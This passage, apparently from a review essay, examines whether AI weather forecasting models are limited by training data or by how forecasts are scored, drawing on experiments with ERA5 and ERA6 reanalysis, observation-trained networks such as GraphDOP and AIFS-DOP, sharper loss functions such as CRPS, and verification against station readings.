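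Yu and colleagues' figures for AIFS imply that one pass through their training years is roughly 50 terabytes, and their comparison of the models extends to about 100 terabytes. Much of the improvement therefore happened during the first pass, when each training step also adds weather states the network hasn't seen. Because longer training and more varied weather increase together at that stage, the exponent can't separate their effects on the error. If the program picks states in random order, as is usual, a network that has completed a tenth of a pass has already trained on samples from all 42 years.

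ERA5 now goes back to 1940, which would double GraphCast's 39 training years. If the formula did apply to years of archive, with an exponent of 0.5, this doubling would cut the typical error by about 16%. In practice the early years would help less, because they have so few observations. Ten times the 42 years that Yu and colleagues used is out of reach, because it would require another 378 years of data.

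Their results do show that the benefit of enlarging a model depends on the amount of training data. With 15 terabytes of data, enlarging Pangu-Weather helped less than enlarging the other models, but with 30 terabytes it helped more. The ranking of the models also changed as training went on, with GraphCast having the lowest loss at 30 terabytes and Aurora at 100.

The two scaling studies differ on how to spend extra computing. Yu and colleagues recommend putting most of it into longer training, whereas Subramanian and colleagues found that as computing increases, the best model size grows slightly faster than the best number of training examples. The two groups used different networks and computing budgets, which may explain the difference. Either way, developers with growing computing budgets will eventually have to train on the same weather data many times.

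### Newer years and missing storms

Both scaling studies used the same training years in every run. Lam and colleagues varied them in a small test of whether GraphCast benefits from recent data. They trained four versions on ERA5 data from 1979 through 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and compared their forecasts for 2021. The version trained through 2017 could still compete with HRES, but the one trained through 2020 better predicted the height of the 500-hectopascal surface.

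Lam and colleagues speculate that the newer data let GraphCast pick up recent weather trends, such as the current phase of El Niño or the effects of climate change. The improvement could also come from having more data, since the last version trained on 42 years and the first on 39, or from having better data, since recent years are better observed and ERA5 is probably more accurate for 2020 than for 1980. Someone could isolate the effect of recency by comparing training on two equally long periods, 1979–2017 and 1982–2020. Whatever the reason, the improvement came from the data, because the network, the score and the speed of checking were the same for all four versions.

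Removing a particular kind of weather from the training data gives a clearer result. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), a paper on simulated rainstorms, describes an experiment that Sun and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it then failed to forecast storms of Category 5, the highest class. They concluded that such models can't extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

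This experiment distinguishes between the two accounts better than the scaling studies do. Developers could check a forecast of a Category 5 storm as quickly as any other hindcast, but the network lacked examples of such storms, and examples of weaker cyclones did not make up for that. The data account leads us to expect this kind of failure, while the narrow form of the verification account does not.

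The experiment removed a type of event rather than a number of years, so it shows that the archive has to cover the weather people want to forecast, but not that a network needs four decades of ordinary weather. A much shorter record might be enough for common weather patterns. Length matters more for rare events, because a short archive may not contain any.

Standard tests can easily miss such gaps. According to the rainstorm paper, randomly dividing data into training and test sets puts similarly extreme storms in both, so a good score is little evidence of skill on storms outside the training range. Global averages also hide the problem. A cyclone with a radius of 300 km covers less than 0.06% of the Earth's surface, so a network could forecast every such storm badly with little effect on its global RMSE.

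More recent models forecast strong cyclones well when their training data includes some. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of the models, in versions meant for operational use, had a larger relative advantage over ENS near cyclones than globally. This is consistent with the experiment that left storms out of the training data, because these models had decades of cyclones to learn from.

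The same evaluation suggests that extra training on a better record changes only part of what a model has learned from its original archive. Developers had given the two operational versions extra training on the starting states of HRES, which come from a newer system with a finer grid than ERA5. The range of storm intensities in their forecasts still stayed close to that in ERA5, but the relation between a storm's wind and its pressure followed the HRES states after a correction for the differences in intensity.

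### ERA6 as a test

ECMWF is producing ERA6, a better record for the full training period (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). The first parts, covering 2007 onwards, should appear towards the end of 2027, and the complete record will go back to at least 1950. ERA6 uses a much newer version of the IFS than ERA5, and its finer grid has about five times as many points. It also includes an ocean model, which should make the exchange of heat and moisture between sea and air more consistent.

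ERA6 could help settle whether the large networks are limited by a shortage of distinct weather or by ERA5's errors. For the years that both records cover, ERA6 will describe the same weather as ERA5. Researchers could train one network on each record, using the same years and grid spacing, for the same number of steps. If the network trained on ERA6 forecast clearly better, ERA5's errors would have been an important part of the limit. If both networks levelled off at the same point, a shortage of distinct weather would be the more likely cause.

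Testing each network against its own record would mix up forecast quality with the difficulty of the target, since a finer record contains small features that are harder to predict. Testing both against weather stations that neither network trained on would be fairer, although both reanalyses use many station reports.

The staged release also gives developers a reason to run a simpler experiment. At first, they will have only about 20 years of ERA6, so a fair comparison requires a network trained on only the same 20 years of ERA5. Scoring that network against one trained on ERA5 from 1979 would show how much the other 28 years contribute. Developers could run this experiment today because it needs no new data.

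## Experiments that replace reanalysis with raw observations

A network trained on ERA6 would still learn from a record whose gaps the IFS had filled. Researchers at ECMWF have trained networks directly on readings from satellites, balloons and weather stations, without reanalysis. If these networks forecast as well as those trained on ERA5, plenty of measurements would be enough to train a good forecasting model. If they fall well short, the physics used to produce ERA5 probably accounts for part of GraphCast's skill.

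### How GraphDOP learns from instrument readings

ECMWF calls this approach direct observation prediction. *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of this kind trained on readings from 2004 to 2021. A reading might be a temperature of 14 °C at a Spanish weather station at 10:20, or the microwave radiation a satellite measured over the Pacific a minute later.

The training program collects all the readings from a 12-hour window, such as 09:00 to 21:00 UTC. A small network for each type of instrument converts its readings into lists of numbers of the same length, so that data from thermometers and satellites can be combined. The encoder then assigns every reading to the nearest point of a mesh with 40,320 points, about 1° apart. This produces a hidden state with 1,024 numbers at each mesh point. None of these numbers has a set meaning such as temperature or wind.

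Next, a transformer advances the hidden state through the following 12 hours. The decoder turns the result into predictions of the readings that instruments took in that second window. For each one it receives the type of instrument, the place and the time, but not the value, and it works from the hidden state at the three nearest mesh points. Only then does the program load the actual readings and calculate the error. For a single window, this is

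$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(\hat y_k-y_k)^2$$

where $y_k$ is a reading, $\hat y_k$ is the prediction for it, and $w_k$ is a weight that the developers chose for that instrument and channel. To forecast further ahead, GraphDOP uses its predicted readings as the input for the next window.

The formula is much like GraphCast's, except that its sum covers only the places where an instrument took a reading, rather than every point of the grid. Where no balloon or aircraft measured the wind 12 km above the Pacific, the program has no wind error to correct. The network can only estimate that wind from satellite readings, using relations it learned in places with both satellite readings and wind measurements. It seems to manage this, as Alexe and colleagues found detailed jet streams in its one-day forecasts over the Pacific, where direct measurements of high-level wind are very scarce.

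Unlike ordinary data assimilation, GraphDOP is not given an observation operator, so it has to learn how radiation relates to temperature. It also has no first guess, so its starting state comes entirely from the latest 12 hours of readings.

Alexe and colleagues still relied partly on reanalysis. They removed some badly wrong station and balloon readings by comparing them with forecasts from the ERA5 system, a step they expect to drop later, and they chose most of their instruments from the list that ERA5 uses. But they left out winds inferred from cloud movement in satellite images, because working out the clouds' height usually requires a physics-based forecast.

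### GraphDOP against the IFS

In the winter of 2022–23, the first version predicted station temperatures a day ahead with 15% less error than the operational IFS. Part of this improvement came from its roughly five-hour advantage in available observations. Its results at longer lead times were mixed, and Alexe and colleagues wrote that its medium-range skill was not yet close to that of the best physics-based forecasts.

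A year later, *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) reported scores for June 2022 from an improved version of GraphDOP. It compared GraphDOP with the IFS on the same grid, about 1° for the upper air and 30 km near the ground, and scored both against instrument readings. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's temperature error at two metres started at 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for the IFS, and the two were level by day four. Its forecasts of wind at ten metres were more accurate than the IFS's for all ten days. In the upper air, GraphDOP was about as accurate as the IFS for the first 24 to 36 hours and less accurate afterwards, most clearly for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface and the wind at 200 hectopascals.

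The surface comparison somewhat favors GraphDOP, because its developers both trained and scored it on station readings. The IFS predicts grid-box averages, which can differ from a thermometer's reading even when the forecast is right. Forecasters often correct for this afterwards. Alexe and colleagues mention that such corrections cut the IFS's errors at stations by 10–15%, which would lower its 2.4 K error to between 2.0 and 2.2 K and close about half of the gap with GraphDOP. The choice of reference also had a large effect on the scores of GraphDOP's first version. Its temperature error near the ground grew quickly after day three when the team scored it against ERA5, but was much lower when they scored it against station readings.

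The upper-air result is harder to dismiss, because GraphDOP fell behind despite having the same advantage of training on the kinds of readings used for scoring. However, all of these results come from a single summer month. Boucher and colleagues found larger errors in winter, which they attribute to less predictable weather and to missing observations of conditions such as snow.

GraphDOP had other disadvantages besides lacking a reanalysis. The first version trained on 18 years of data, less than half of GraphCast's 39, and lacked data from an important group of satellite humidity sensors. Its 12-hour window also excludes older information that 4D-Var would carry forward in its first guess. So the absence of ERA5's physics can't explain all of GraphDOP's upper-air deficit.

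### A reanalysis without a physics-based model

ECMWF's next system, AIFS-DOP, is a version of the AIFS trained on observations and is described in a June 2026 preprint. It uses a longer window, the preceding 30 hours of readings. According to ECMWF, the researchers used it to reconstruct the global state of the weather every six hours from 1981 to 2022, on a grid with points about 112 km apart. Generating all 42 years took one working day, while ERA5, which has a much finer grid, took years to produce on a supercomputer.

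The researchers compared both records with observations that had gone into neither. For high-level winds, the new record's errors were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. For some surface variables, they fell between those of ERA-Interim and ERA5, so a network without a reanalysis as its target was slightly more accurate than the record ECMWF was making by traditional means until a few years ago. The network also reproduced the balance between wind and pressure, including how it changes with latitude because of the Earth's rotation. AIFS-DOP had to learn this balance from scattered readings, without the equations that produce it in the IFS.

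The new record is clearly worse in other respects. It is too humid in very dry air, such as the stratosphere. It also smooths out small features and makes hurricanes too weak, as expected on such a coarse grid. A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the record could replace ERA5 as training data. Testing that would require training one forecasting network on each record, with the same years and grid spacing, and scoring both against independent readings.

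By November 2026, ECMWF was running AIFS-DOP prototypes every day on live observations, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the prototypes build a starting state by stepping through five six-hour windows of observations, and can deliver a forecast within minutes of receiving the latest ones. They use no analysis at the start and no reanalysis in training. However, their inputs include cloud-movement winds, which GraphDOP's developers had rejected because they depend on physics-based forecasts.

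### Where reanalysis enters other systems

Several other groups have built systems that start from observations, and people sometimes describe these as free of physics-based forecasting. Most still needed ERA5 in training:

| System | Reanalysis or analysis in training | What a forecast starts from |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | ERA5 as input and target | An analysis or reanalysis |
| Aardvark | ERA5 first, then observations | Observations |
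| HealDA with an existing forecast network | ERA5 as the target | Observations |
| FuXiWeather2 | ERA5 and direct readings as joint targets | Observations and its own previous forecast |
| WeatherNext 3 | ERA5 and HRES data, plus observations | An analysis and recent satellite images |
| GraphDOP | Only to filter out faulty readings | 12 hours of observations |
| AIFS-DOP | Not as a target | 30 hours of observations |

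Vaughan and colleagues (2024) trained Aardvark first on ERA5 and then on observations. It turns raw readings into a global forecast on a grid of about 1.4°. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *HealDA* that it matches HRES only at the longest lead times, where its forecasts are visibly smoothed. Smoothing lowers the RMSE of an uncertain forecast without adding information about the weather.

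*FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest reported results of these experiments. It trained one network to estimate the current weather and another to forecast it. The first network combines new observations with a six-hour forecast from the second, so the system supplies its own first guess. In the test, it started from a blank atmosphere in June 2023, took ten days to settle and then ran for a year with no outside analysis. Xu and colleagues report that its forecasts beat HRES on 91% of their measures, and that its estimates of the current weather were more accurate than ERA5's near the ground and in the lower atmosphere.

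FuXiWeather2's training still relied on physics in two ways. One of its two training targets was ERA5, and the other was direct readings from stations, balloons and ships. Because some of the satellite instruments were too new to have long records, Xu and colleagues also used physical models to calculate what those instruments would have measured before June 2023. The 91% also needs some caution, because FuXiWeather2 uses satellite readings from up to five hours after the nominal start of a forecast, while HRES uses them only up to three hours after.

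### Errors in the starting state

HealDA is the most useful of these systems for finding out what goes wrong without a physics-based analysis, because it only estimates the current weather, using 24 hours of observations. An existing network then makes the forecast. Gupta and colleagues could therefore run the same forecast network twice, once from HealDA's estimate and once from ERA5.

They express the growth of forecast errors as

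$$\|\delta x_t\|\approx\|\delta x_0\|\,e^{(\lambda+\delta\lambda)t}$$

Here $\delta x_0$ is the error in the starting state, $\delta x_t$ is the error after time $t$, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the atmosphere amplifies errors, and $\delta\lambda$ is the extra growth from flaws in the forecast model. A worse forecast could come from a larger starting error, or from faster error growth if networks trained only on ERA5 handled HealDA's output poorly.

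Forecasts started from HealDA's estimates were less accurate because of the error in those estimates. With FourCastNet 3, they lost at most 12 to 18 hours of lead time compared with forecasts started from ERA5, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the forecasts ran. Microsoft's Aurora lost about 12 hours, and another network, FengWu, lost 18 to 24. None of the three models needed retraining to use HealDA's estimates.

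These losses are about what we would expect from the formula. HealDA's estimates of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface differ from ERA5 by about 5 metres, twice as much as HRES's starting state does. Gupta and colleagues say forecast errors roughly double each day, so a forecast that starts with twice the error should lose about a day of lead time, and one that starts with one and a half times the error should lose about 14 hours. HealDA with FourCastNet 3 trailed ECMWF's ENS by a little less than a day.

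So estimating the current weather has been harder for networks than forecasting from a good estimate, and Gupta and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Over six hours, the weather at any place depends on conditions within about 1,000 km. When a network learns to forecast, each 1,000 km square can therefore serve as a nearly separate training example, and the globe has about 500 of them. Estimating the whole atmosphere from scattered readings is a global problem, so each day is closer to a single example, and 20 years provide only about 7,300. HealDA did overfit, as expected, and its errors in large-scale patterns were much smaller for a year it had trained on than for a new one. Adding a first guess improved the estimates by only about 10%, and the team thinks more training data is the best remedy.

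Their diagnosis fits well with the view that abundant past data drove progress. Scoring an estimate against ERA5 is as quick and objective as scoring a forecast, but ERA5 contains far fewer useful examples for estimation, which is the harder task.

### A fault that GraphCast didn't copy

HealDA learns to reproduce ERA5, so it can hardly be more accurate than ERA5. However, Christensen and colleagues found that GraphCast, which also trained on ERA5, didn't reproduce that dataset's false warm patches over the Ethiopian Highlands.

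This makes sense because a network trained to reduce squared error does best by forecasting the average of any error in the data that it can't predict. If a false warming of 5 °C appears on 7% of mornings and nothing in the earlier weather predicts it, the average shift is 0.07 × 5, or 0.35 °C, which would hardly be visible. If the false warming appeared every morning, GraphCast would learn it and reproduce it in full. Training on a flawed record can thus remove irregular errors while preserving regular ones. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) say that analyses have known biases in rainfall and surface temperature, and that networks trained only on analyses inherit them.

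### Distilled physics or a convenient format

In machine learning, distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of another, usually slower system. On one reading of the evidence, this happened in weather forecasting. ECMWF spent decades improving the IFS and used it to estimate the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1979, and GraphCast then learned a fast version of the result.

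Networks trained on ERA5 can distil the IFS at short range, where it is very good. New observations correct ERA5's simulated atmosphere in every 12-hour window, so the large errors that the IFS would develop by day ten never enter the training data. This could explain how the networks beat HRES at forecasting ten days ahead, which a mere copy of the IFS wouldn't do.

WeatherNext 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in September 2026, shows why this filled-in record is still very helpful where there are no weather stations, even though it is less accurate than a thermometer. The model adds satellite images and station readings to the usual analyses. At stations it had never trained on, its temperature scores at short lead times were up to 40% better than those of ENS. Evidently the station readings contained information that the analyses lacked. But when Rasp and colleagues trained the station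 forecasts on real stations alone, they found strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They fixed most of this by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 or HRES.

The other reading is that reanalysis was a convenient format for early networks, which needed a value at every grid point, and that developers now need it less. ObsCast, a regional system from Microsoft, is good evidence for this. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained one network to estimate the weather at stations from satellite, radar and nearby station data. They ran it at every grid point to create a complete historical record, then trained a second network to forecast that record from raw observations. Over the United States, the forecasts beat NOAA's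 3 km physics-based model on most surface measures for 18 hours, although NOAA's model was slightly better for temperature after 14 hours.

ObsCast's developers still wanted a gap-free record, but they made one without physics. A forecasting system can therefore learn from a record that is gap-free like ERA5 but not built with physics, at least for forecasts less than a day ahead over land with many instruments. ObsCast did worst along the Canadian border, where weather enters from outside its region. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, globally, systems trained only on observations are still significantly less accurate than operational physics-based forecasts.

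At present, the distillation reading fits upper-air forecasts beyond a day or two better, and the convenience reading fits short-range forecasts near the ground better. This weakens the data account only if that account requires a clean record, because networks have learned a great deal from decades of noisy and patchy observations. The results don't support the verification account much either. GraphDOP's developers could check its predictions against past observations immediately, yet its upper-air forecasts fell behind. Noise in the observations may explain part of that.

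ECMWF treats analysis-based and observation-based forecasting as parallel, complementary streams in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, a set of slides by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (April 2026). It also expects ERA5 and ERA6 to remain the training data for the leading AI forecasting systems.

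## Experiments that change the score while the data stay the same

ECMWF's experiments with raw observations changed the data but kept much the same kind of score. Other developers have kept the archive and changed the score that networks are trained to minimize. Their experiments come closest to a direct test of the verification account, which implies that a better check should produce a better forecaster from the same data. Most of these developers wanted to fix the blurred forecasts that come from training on squared error.

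### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose a storm brings winds of 20 metres per second to one grid cell while the air is calm everywhere else. A forecaster predicts the storm at full strength but puts it one cell too far east. The forecast is wrong by 20 in the cell that the storm hit and by 20 in the cell next door, so the squared errors add up to 800. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of no storm is wrong only in the first cell, so it gets a better score of 400, even though most people in the storm's path would rather have had the first forecast.

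Now suppose today's weather leaves it equally likely that the storm will hit either of two neighbouring cells. Averaged over the two outcomes, the possible forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s in one of the two cells | 400 | 20 |
| No storm | 400 | 20 |
| 10 m/s in both cells | 200 | 20 |

A network trained on squared error will learn to forecast 10 metres per second in both cells, although that outcome can't happen. Absolute error, which Pangu-Weather's developers used, doesn't solve the problem. The three forecasts here have the same expected absolute error, and if the storm were equally likely to hit any of three cells, forecasting no storm would have the lowest expected absolute error.

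A more general version of the argument comes from Canada's weather service, where Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, considered a quantity that varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. If the forecast varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and has a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth, its expected squared error is

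$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho$$

The error is lowest when $\sigma=\rho$. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as real weather has an error of 0.8, and one that varies only 0.6 times as much has an error of 0.64. If the correlation drops below 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation has a larger error than one that predicts the average everywhere.

Small weather features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so the network weakens them first. Subich and colleagues tracked temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast. The network quickly learned to weaken these patterns, then partly restored them as it got better at predicting them. Throughout, their strength in the forecast stayed close to their correlation with the truth, as the formula implies. In the full version of GraphCast, which has grid points about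 28 km apart, five-day forecasts lose a quarter of the variation at wavelengths of 1,250 km.

The main comparisons with HRES are open to doubt because blurring can improve a forecast's score, and a physics-based model doesn't blur its forecasts for that purpose. Lam and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared GraphCast with HRES after optimal blurring. GraphCast still scored better, so its advantage did not come only from its smoothness.

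### Restoring the fine detail

To remove the incentive to blur, Subich's team rewrote the squared error. They split each weather map into waves of different lengths, much as a sound engineer splits a recording into pitches. For waves of length $k$, let $a_k$ be their strength in the forecast, $b_k$ their strength in the recorded weather, and $c_k$ a measure of how well the two line up, with 1 for a perfect match. The squared error is then

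$$\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2+2\,a_k b_k\,(1-c_k)$$

The first part penalises waves of the wrong strength and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. But a network can also shrink the second part by weakening its own waves, because $a_k$ appears in it. Subich and colleagues replaced $a_k b_k$ with the larger of $a_k^2$ and $b_k^2$:

$$\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2+2\max(a_k^2,b_k^2)\,(1-c_k)$$

For waves with a true strength of 1 and a match of 0.6, weakening the forecast waves from 1 to 0.6 lowers the ordinary squared error from 0.8 to 0.64 but raises the adjusted error from 0.8 to 0.96. Under the adjusted error, the network therefore does best by making waves of realistic strength, even when it can't place them well.

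The team trained an existing GraphCast model further with this loss. The extra training took about 26 chip-days, compared with roughly a chip-year to train a model of similar size from scratch. It used the starting states of HRES for 2016–2021, which the original model had already trained on after ERA5, so it added no new weather data.

The effective resolution of five-day forecasts went from 1,250 km to 160 km, though the two figures aren't quite comparable. The first is the wavelength at which the original model has lost a quarter of the variation, and the second is the wavelength below which the new model has slightly too much. The results for tropical cyclones are easier to interpret. In forecasts from the summer of 2022, the original GraphCast made storms too weak, and increasingly so at longer lead times, while the retrained version kept them about as strong as in the HRES states. Both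 versions placed the storms equally well. Five days before Hurricane Ian reached Florida, both forecast its position to within about 125 km, but the original predicted a far weaker hurricane.

Subramanian and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in their scaling study. They took one partly trained network and completed the last 5% of its training, about 1,200 training steps, in several ways, always on ERA5. When they trained it on four-step forecasts instead of one-step forecasts, its RMSE fell but its forecasts became smoother. When they used the adjusted loss, the forecasts kept their fine detail, most visibly in humidity about 3 km up, and the RMSE hardly changed.

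### Training on the ensemble score

A developer can also avoid blurring by having the model produce several forecasts and training it on the CRPS, the usual score for ensembles. In the storm example, suppose an ensemble has two forecasts, one with the storm in the first cell and one with it in the second. The CRPS is 5 in each cell, or 10 in total, which is better than the 20 scored by the blurred forecast of 10 metres per second in both cells.

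ECMWF built a version of its own neural-network system on this principle, described in *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). The network receives random noise along with the current weather, and different noise produces a different member. During training, the program makes only two or four members at a time and scores them against the one recorded state. The ordinary CRPS favours too little spread in such small ensembles. A standard correction removes this bias, but if one of two members is exactly right, it lets the other predict anything without penalty. The team therefore used a mixture of 95% corrected and 5% ordinary CRPS, which prevents this.

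The earlier AIFS, trained on squared error, loses small features as a forecast proceeds, but members of the AIFS-CRPS ensemble show no visible blurring even on day ten. From February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. Because this compares a neural network with a physics-based model, it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the score. A network trained on squared error would presumably have part of the same advantage.

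The new score also wasn't enough to produce realistic detail. In early versions of AIFS-CRPS, small-scale noise built up as the forecast ran, until the lines on pressure maps became wiggly. Like GraphCast, the network forecasts a change to the previous state, so to move a storm it has to cancel the storm exactly at its old location. Any small error leaves a remnant that carries into the next step. Lang and colleagues solved this by reducing the previous state to a grid spacing of about 300 km before adding the change, which removes the remnants.

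Google DeepMind's FGN, which outperforms GenCast on nearly every variable and lead time, also trains on the CRPS. Here too the score was only one of several changes, so FGN's advantage can't all be credited to it. For instance, FGN also combines several separately trained networks.

The CRPS also fails to penalize some impossible forecasts when a program computes it separately at each grid point. Suppose one member of the ensemble predicts a storm in both cells and the other predicts no storm. Each cell still has one member at 20 and one at 0, so the CRPS is still 10. But neither member describes weather that could occur, since there is only one storm. A developer could ruin every member of a perfect ensemble by shuffling the members independently at each grid point, and the score would not change.

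In *FourCastNet 3*, Nvidia's Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by adding a second CRPS term, which compares the strength and position of waves across the whole map. Their model beat ECMWF's ensemble and nearly matched GenCast on forecasts for 2020. It makes a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one chip, roughly eight times as fast as GenCast. On day 15, the variation at each wavelength is still within about 20% of that in ERA5.

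Bonev and colleagues only "postulate" that the new score and the network's design together produced this realism. They had also built the network around operations suited to a sphere and had it predict the next state directly instead of a change, and their main comparison didn't separate the effects of the score and the design. NeuralGCM, the hybrid of physics and machine learning, was also trained on the CRPS with an additional term for waves, yet Bonev and colleagues' measurements show that its forecasts still blur fine detail. FGN, by contrast, learned realistic spatial patterns from a score applied point by point, probably because one small set of random numbers drives its whole map, so it can't easily vary neighbouring places independently.

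The weights within a score also affect what a network learns. Lang's team trained two versions of AIFS-CRPS. In the version with the finer grid, each level's weight was proportional to its pressure, so the 50-hectopascal level counted for a twentieth as much as the ground. In the coarser version, no level counted for less than a fifth as much. The finer version forecast most things better but did worse at and above the 100-hectopascal level, which the team attributes to the weights. Low weights may also explain why GraphCast was less accurate than HRES in the stratosphere.

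### How objective the check is

Wei's first condition for a verifiable task is that everyone agrees what a good answer is. Forecasters learned early that a plausible score can contradict that agreement. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army's Signal Service published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

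Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Critics soon pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. This constant forecast scores higher because tornadoes are rare, but it would have missed all 51 of them. The same year, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert proposed dividing the number of correct tornado forecasts by the number of cases in which a tornado was forecast or occurred. This measure gives Finley 28 out of 123, or 23%, and the constant forecast zero.

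Meteorologists still use Gilbert's measure, now often called the critical success index, to score rain forecasts, but it too can miss what forecasters value. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*, tested neural networks that predict rain over the next 90 minutes. More than 50 meteorologists compared the forecasts, and in 89% of cases they ranked one model, which produced sharp, realistic rain maps, ahead of two rivals. Networks with blurred maps also did well on the critical success index, so that score wouldn't have revealed such a clear preference. In this study, the meteorologists' slow, subjective comparison was more informative than the score.

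Which forecast scores better can also depend on the record used to check it. Suppose a thermometer in a valley reads 10 °C and ERA5 gives 12 °C for the grid box around it. A network that has learned to match ERA5 predicts 12 °C, and a rival predicts 10.5 °C. The network's error is 1.5 °C smaller than the rival's when both are checked against ERA5, but 1.5 °C larger when they are checked against the thermometer.

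Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023), of the forecasting company Excarta, found a milder case of this with FourCastNet, an early neural network, in *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*. They collected over 700 million readings from weather stations and airports for 2020. Their version of FourCastNet clearly beat the IFS over the first two days when scored against ERA5, but the two were almost identical in every region when scored against the station readings. In the station test, they also started FourCastNet from a coarser version of ERA5 to imitate the less accurate data available to a live forecast. This made its forecasts noticeably worse, so it must account for some of the lost advantage.

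Lang and colleagues scored the same forecasts from the finer and coarser versions of AIFS-CRPS against both ECMWF's analyses and weather-balloon measurements. For wind and temperature at 850 hectopascals, the finer version scored worse than the coarser one against the analyses but much better against the balloons.

Switching from one analysis to another can change a network's score considerably, even when both come from ECMWF. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, trained a network called MOSAIC on ERA5 with the CRPS. When they started and scored it with ERA5, it beat ECMWF's ensemble on 99.5% of 190 combinations of variable and lead time. When they used the HRES starting states for both purposes, the share fell to 58.4%. Evidently, not everything a network learns from ERA5 alone carries over to a very similar record.

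Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, conclude that public comparisons of weather models should include real observations as well as analyses. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because interpreting station data takes expertise and developers could fit their models to a fixed set of stations. They also ask whether it is circular to train and evaluate a model on the same scoring rule. To some extent it is, because a network trained to lower its RMSE will score well on RMSE, and that score won't show the blurring that helped lower it. Bröcker and colleagues suspect that blurring persisted partly because "objective" scores can favour properties that users don't want. They cite Storm Ciarán, which hit western Europe in November 2023. AI models generally predicted its track correctly but not the strength of its winds.

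### What the new scores left unchanged

On the verification account, networks should improve at whatever a new score measures, and they did. Using archives that their predecessors had already used, developers produced forecasts with stronger storms, sharper maps and better-calibrated ensembles. In Wei's terms, squared error was a noisy check of storm forecasts, and a less noisy one helped.

But the retrained GraphCast placed cyclones no better than the original. When Subich and colleagues combined forecasts started at different times into makeshift ensembles, the new version's CRPS improved, but the error of the ensemble average barely changed. The new loss mostly changed how the forecasts represented uncertainty, and did little to improve predictions of where a storm would go. This is roughly what we would expect under the data account if the archive sets the limit. A less interesting explanation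 is that large-scale winds steer cyclones, and GraphCast had already learned to predict those well from training on squared error, so a loss designed to restore small features had little to correct.

None of these experiments tests how much a better score can make up for missing data. That would require training networks on, say, five, ten and forty years of ERA5 with each of several scores. Each loss also uses recorded weather to judge the forecast, and the adjusted squared error needs the whole recorded map to calculate how strong the waves should be.

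Park's team instead made the task harder while keeping the size of the archive and the score, the CRPS, the same. They trained the designs of FGN and FourCastNet 3 on a coarse version of ERA5 for 1979–2017 to predict the weather 12 hours, one day, three days or five days ahead in a single jump. With the shorter jumps, the networks generally kept improving on years outside the training data. With jumps of three and five days, they improved on those years for a while and then got worse, even as their scores on the training years continued to improve. A proper score and 39 years of weather therefore didn't prevent overfitting when the present weather was a weak enough predictor of the future weather.

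Park and colleagues then added a second task to the training objective, in which the network predicted the future weather from the present weather and a copy of that future weather with varying amounts of noise. This reduced overfitting and lowered the CRPS of three-day jumps by 8–9%, compared with less than 1% for 12-hour jumps. But FGN's design was more accurate when it reached day three in six ordinary 12-hour steps, with a normalised CRPS of 0.142, against 0.169 for the improved three-day jump and 0.187 for the original one. The new objective recovered some of the accuracy lost to overfitting, but using short steps recovered more, because the network could learn them from the same 39 years of data without overfitting.

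## Live forecasts and the cost of waiting for the answer

Like most researchers who compared training scores, Park's team tested its networks on past weather. Nobody can tune a model to the outcome of a live forecast, even by accident, because the weather hasn't happened yet. A live forecast also can't start from ERA5, because the preliminary version takes about five days to appear and the final one takes two to three months, according to Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*. The networks in operational use therefore start from analyses that forecasting centres make by conventional data assimilation, although ECMWF also runs its observation-only prototype every day.

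### The AIFS in daily use

ECMWF put the single-forecast version of the AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, compare both with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. The AIFS did better on most variables, near the ground and higher up, and its medium-range errors were typically 5–15% smaller. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to gaining half a day to a day of lead time.

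The ensemble version was developed from AIFS-CRPS, which scored 5–20% better than the physics-based ensemble on most variables in tests on 2024 weather. So most of that advantage remained in live use. The slightly lower live range doesn't necessarily mean the network did worse, because the two comparisons cover different variables and months, and because ECMWF upgraded the physics-based IFS in November 2024, raising its medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent.

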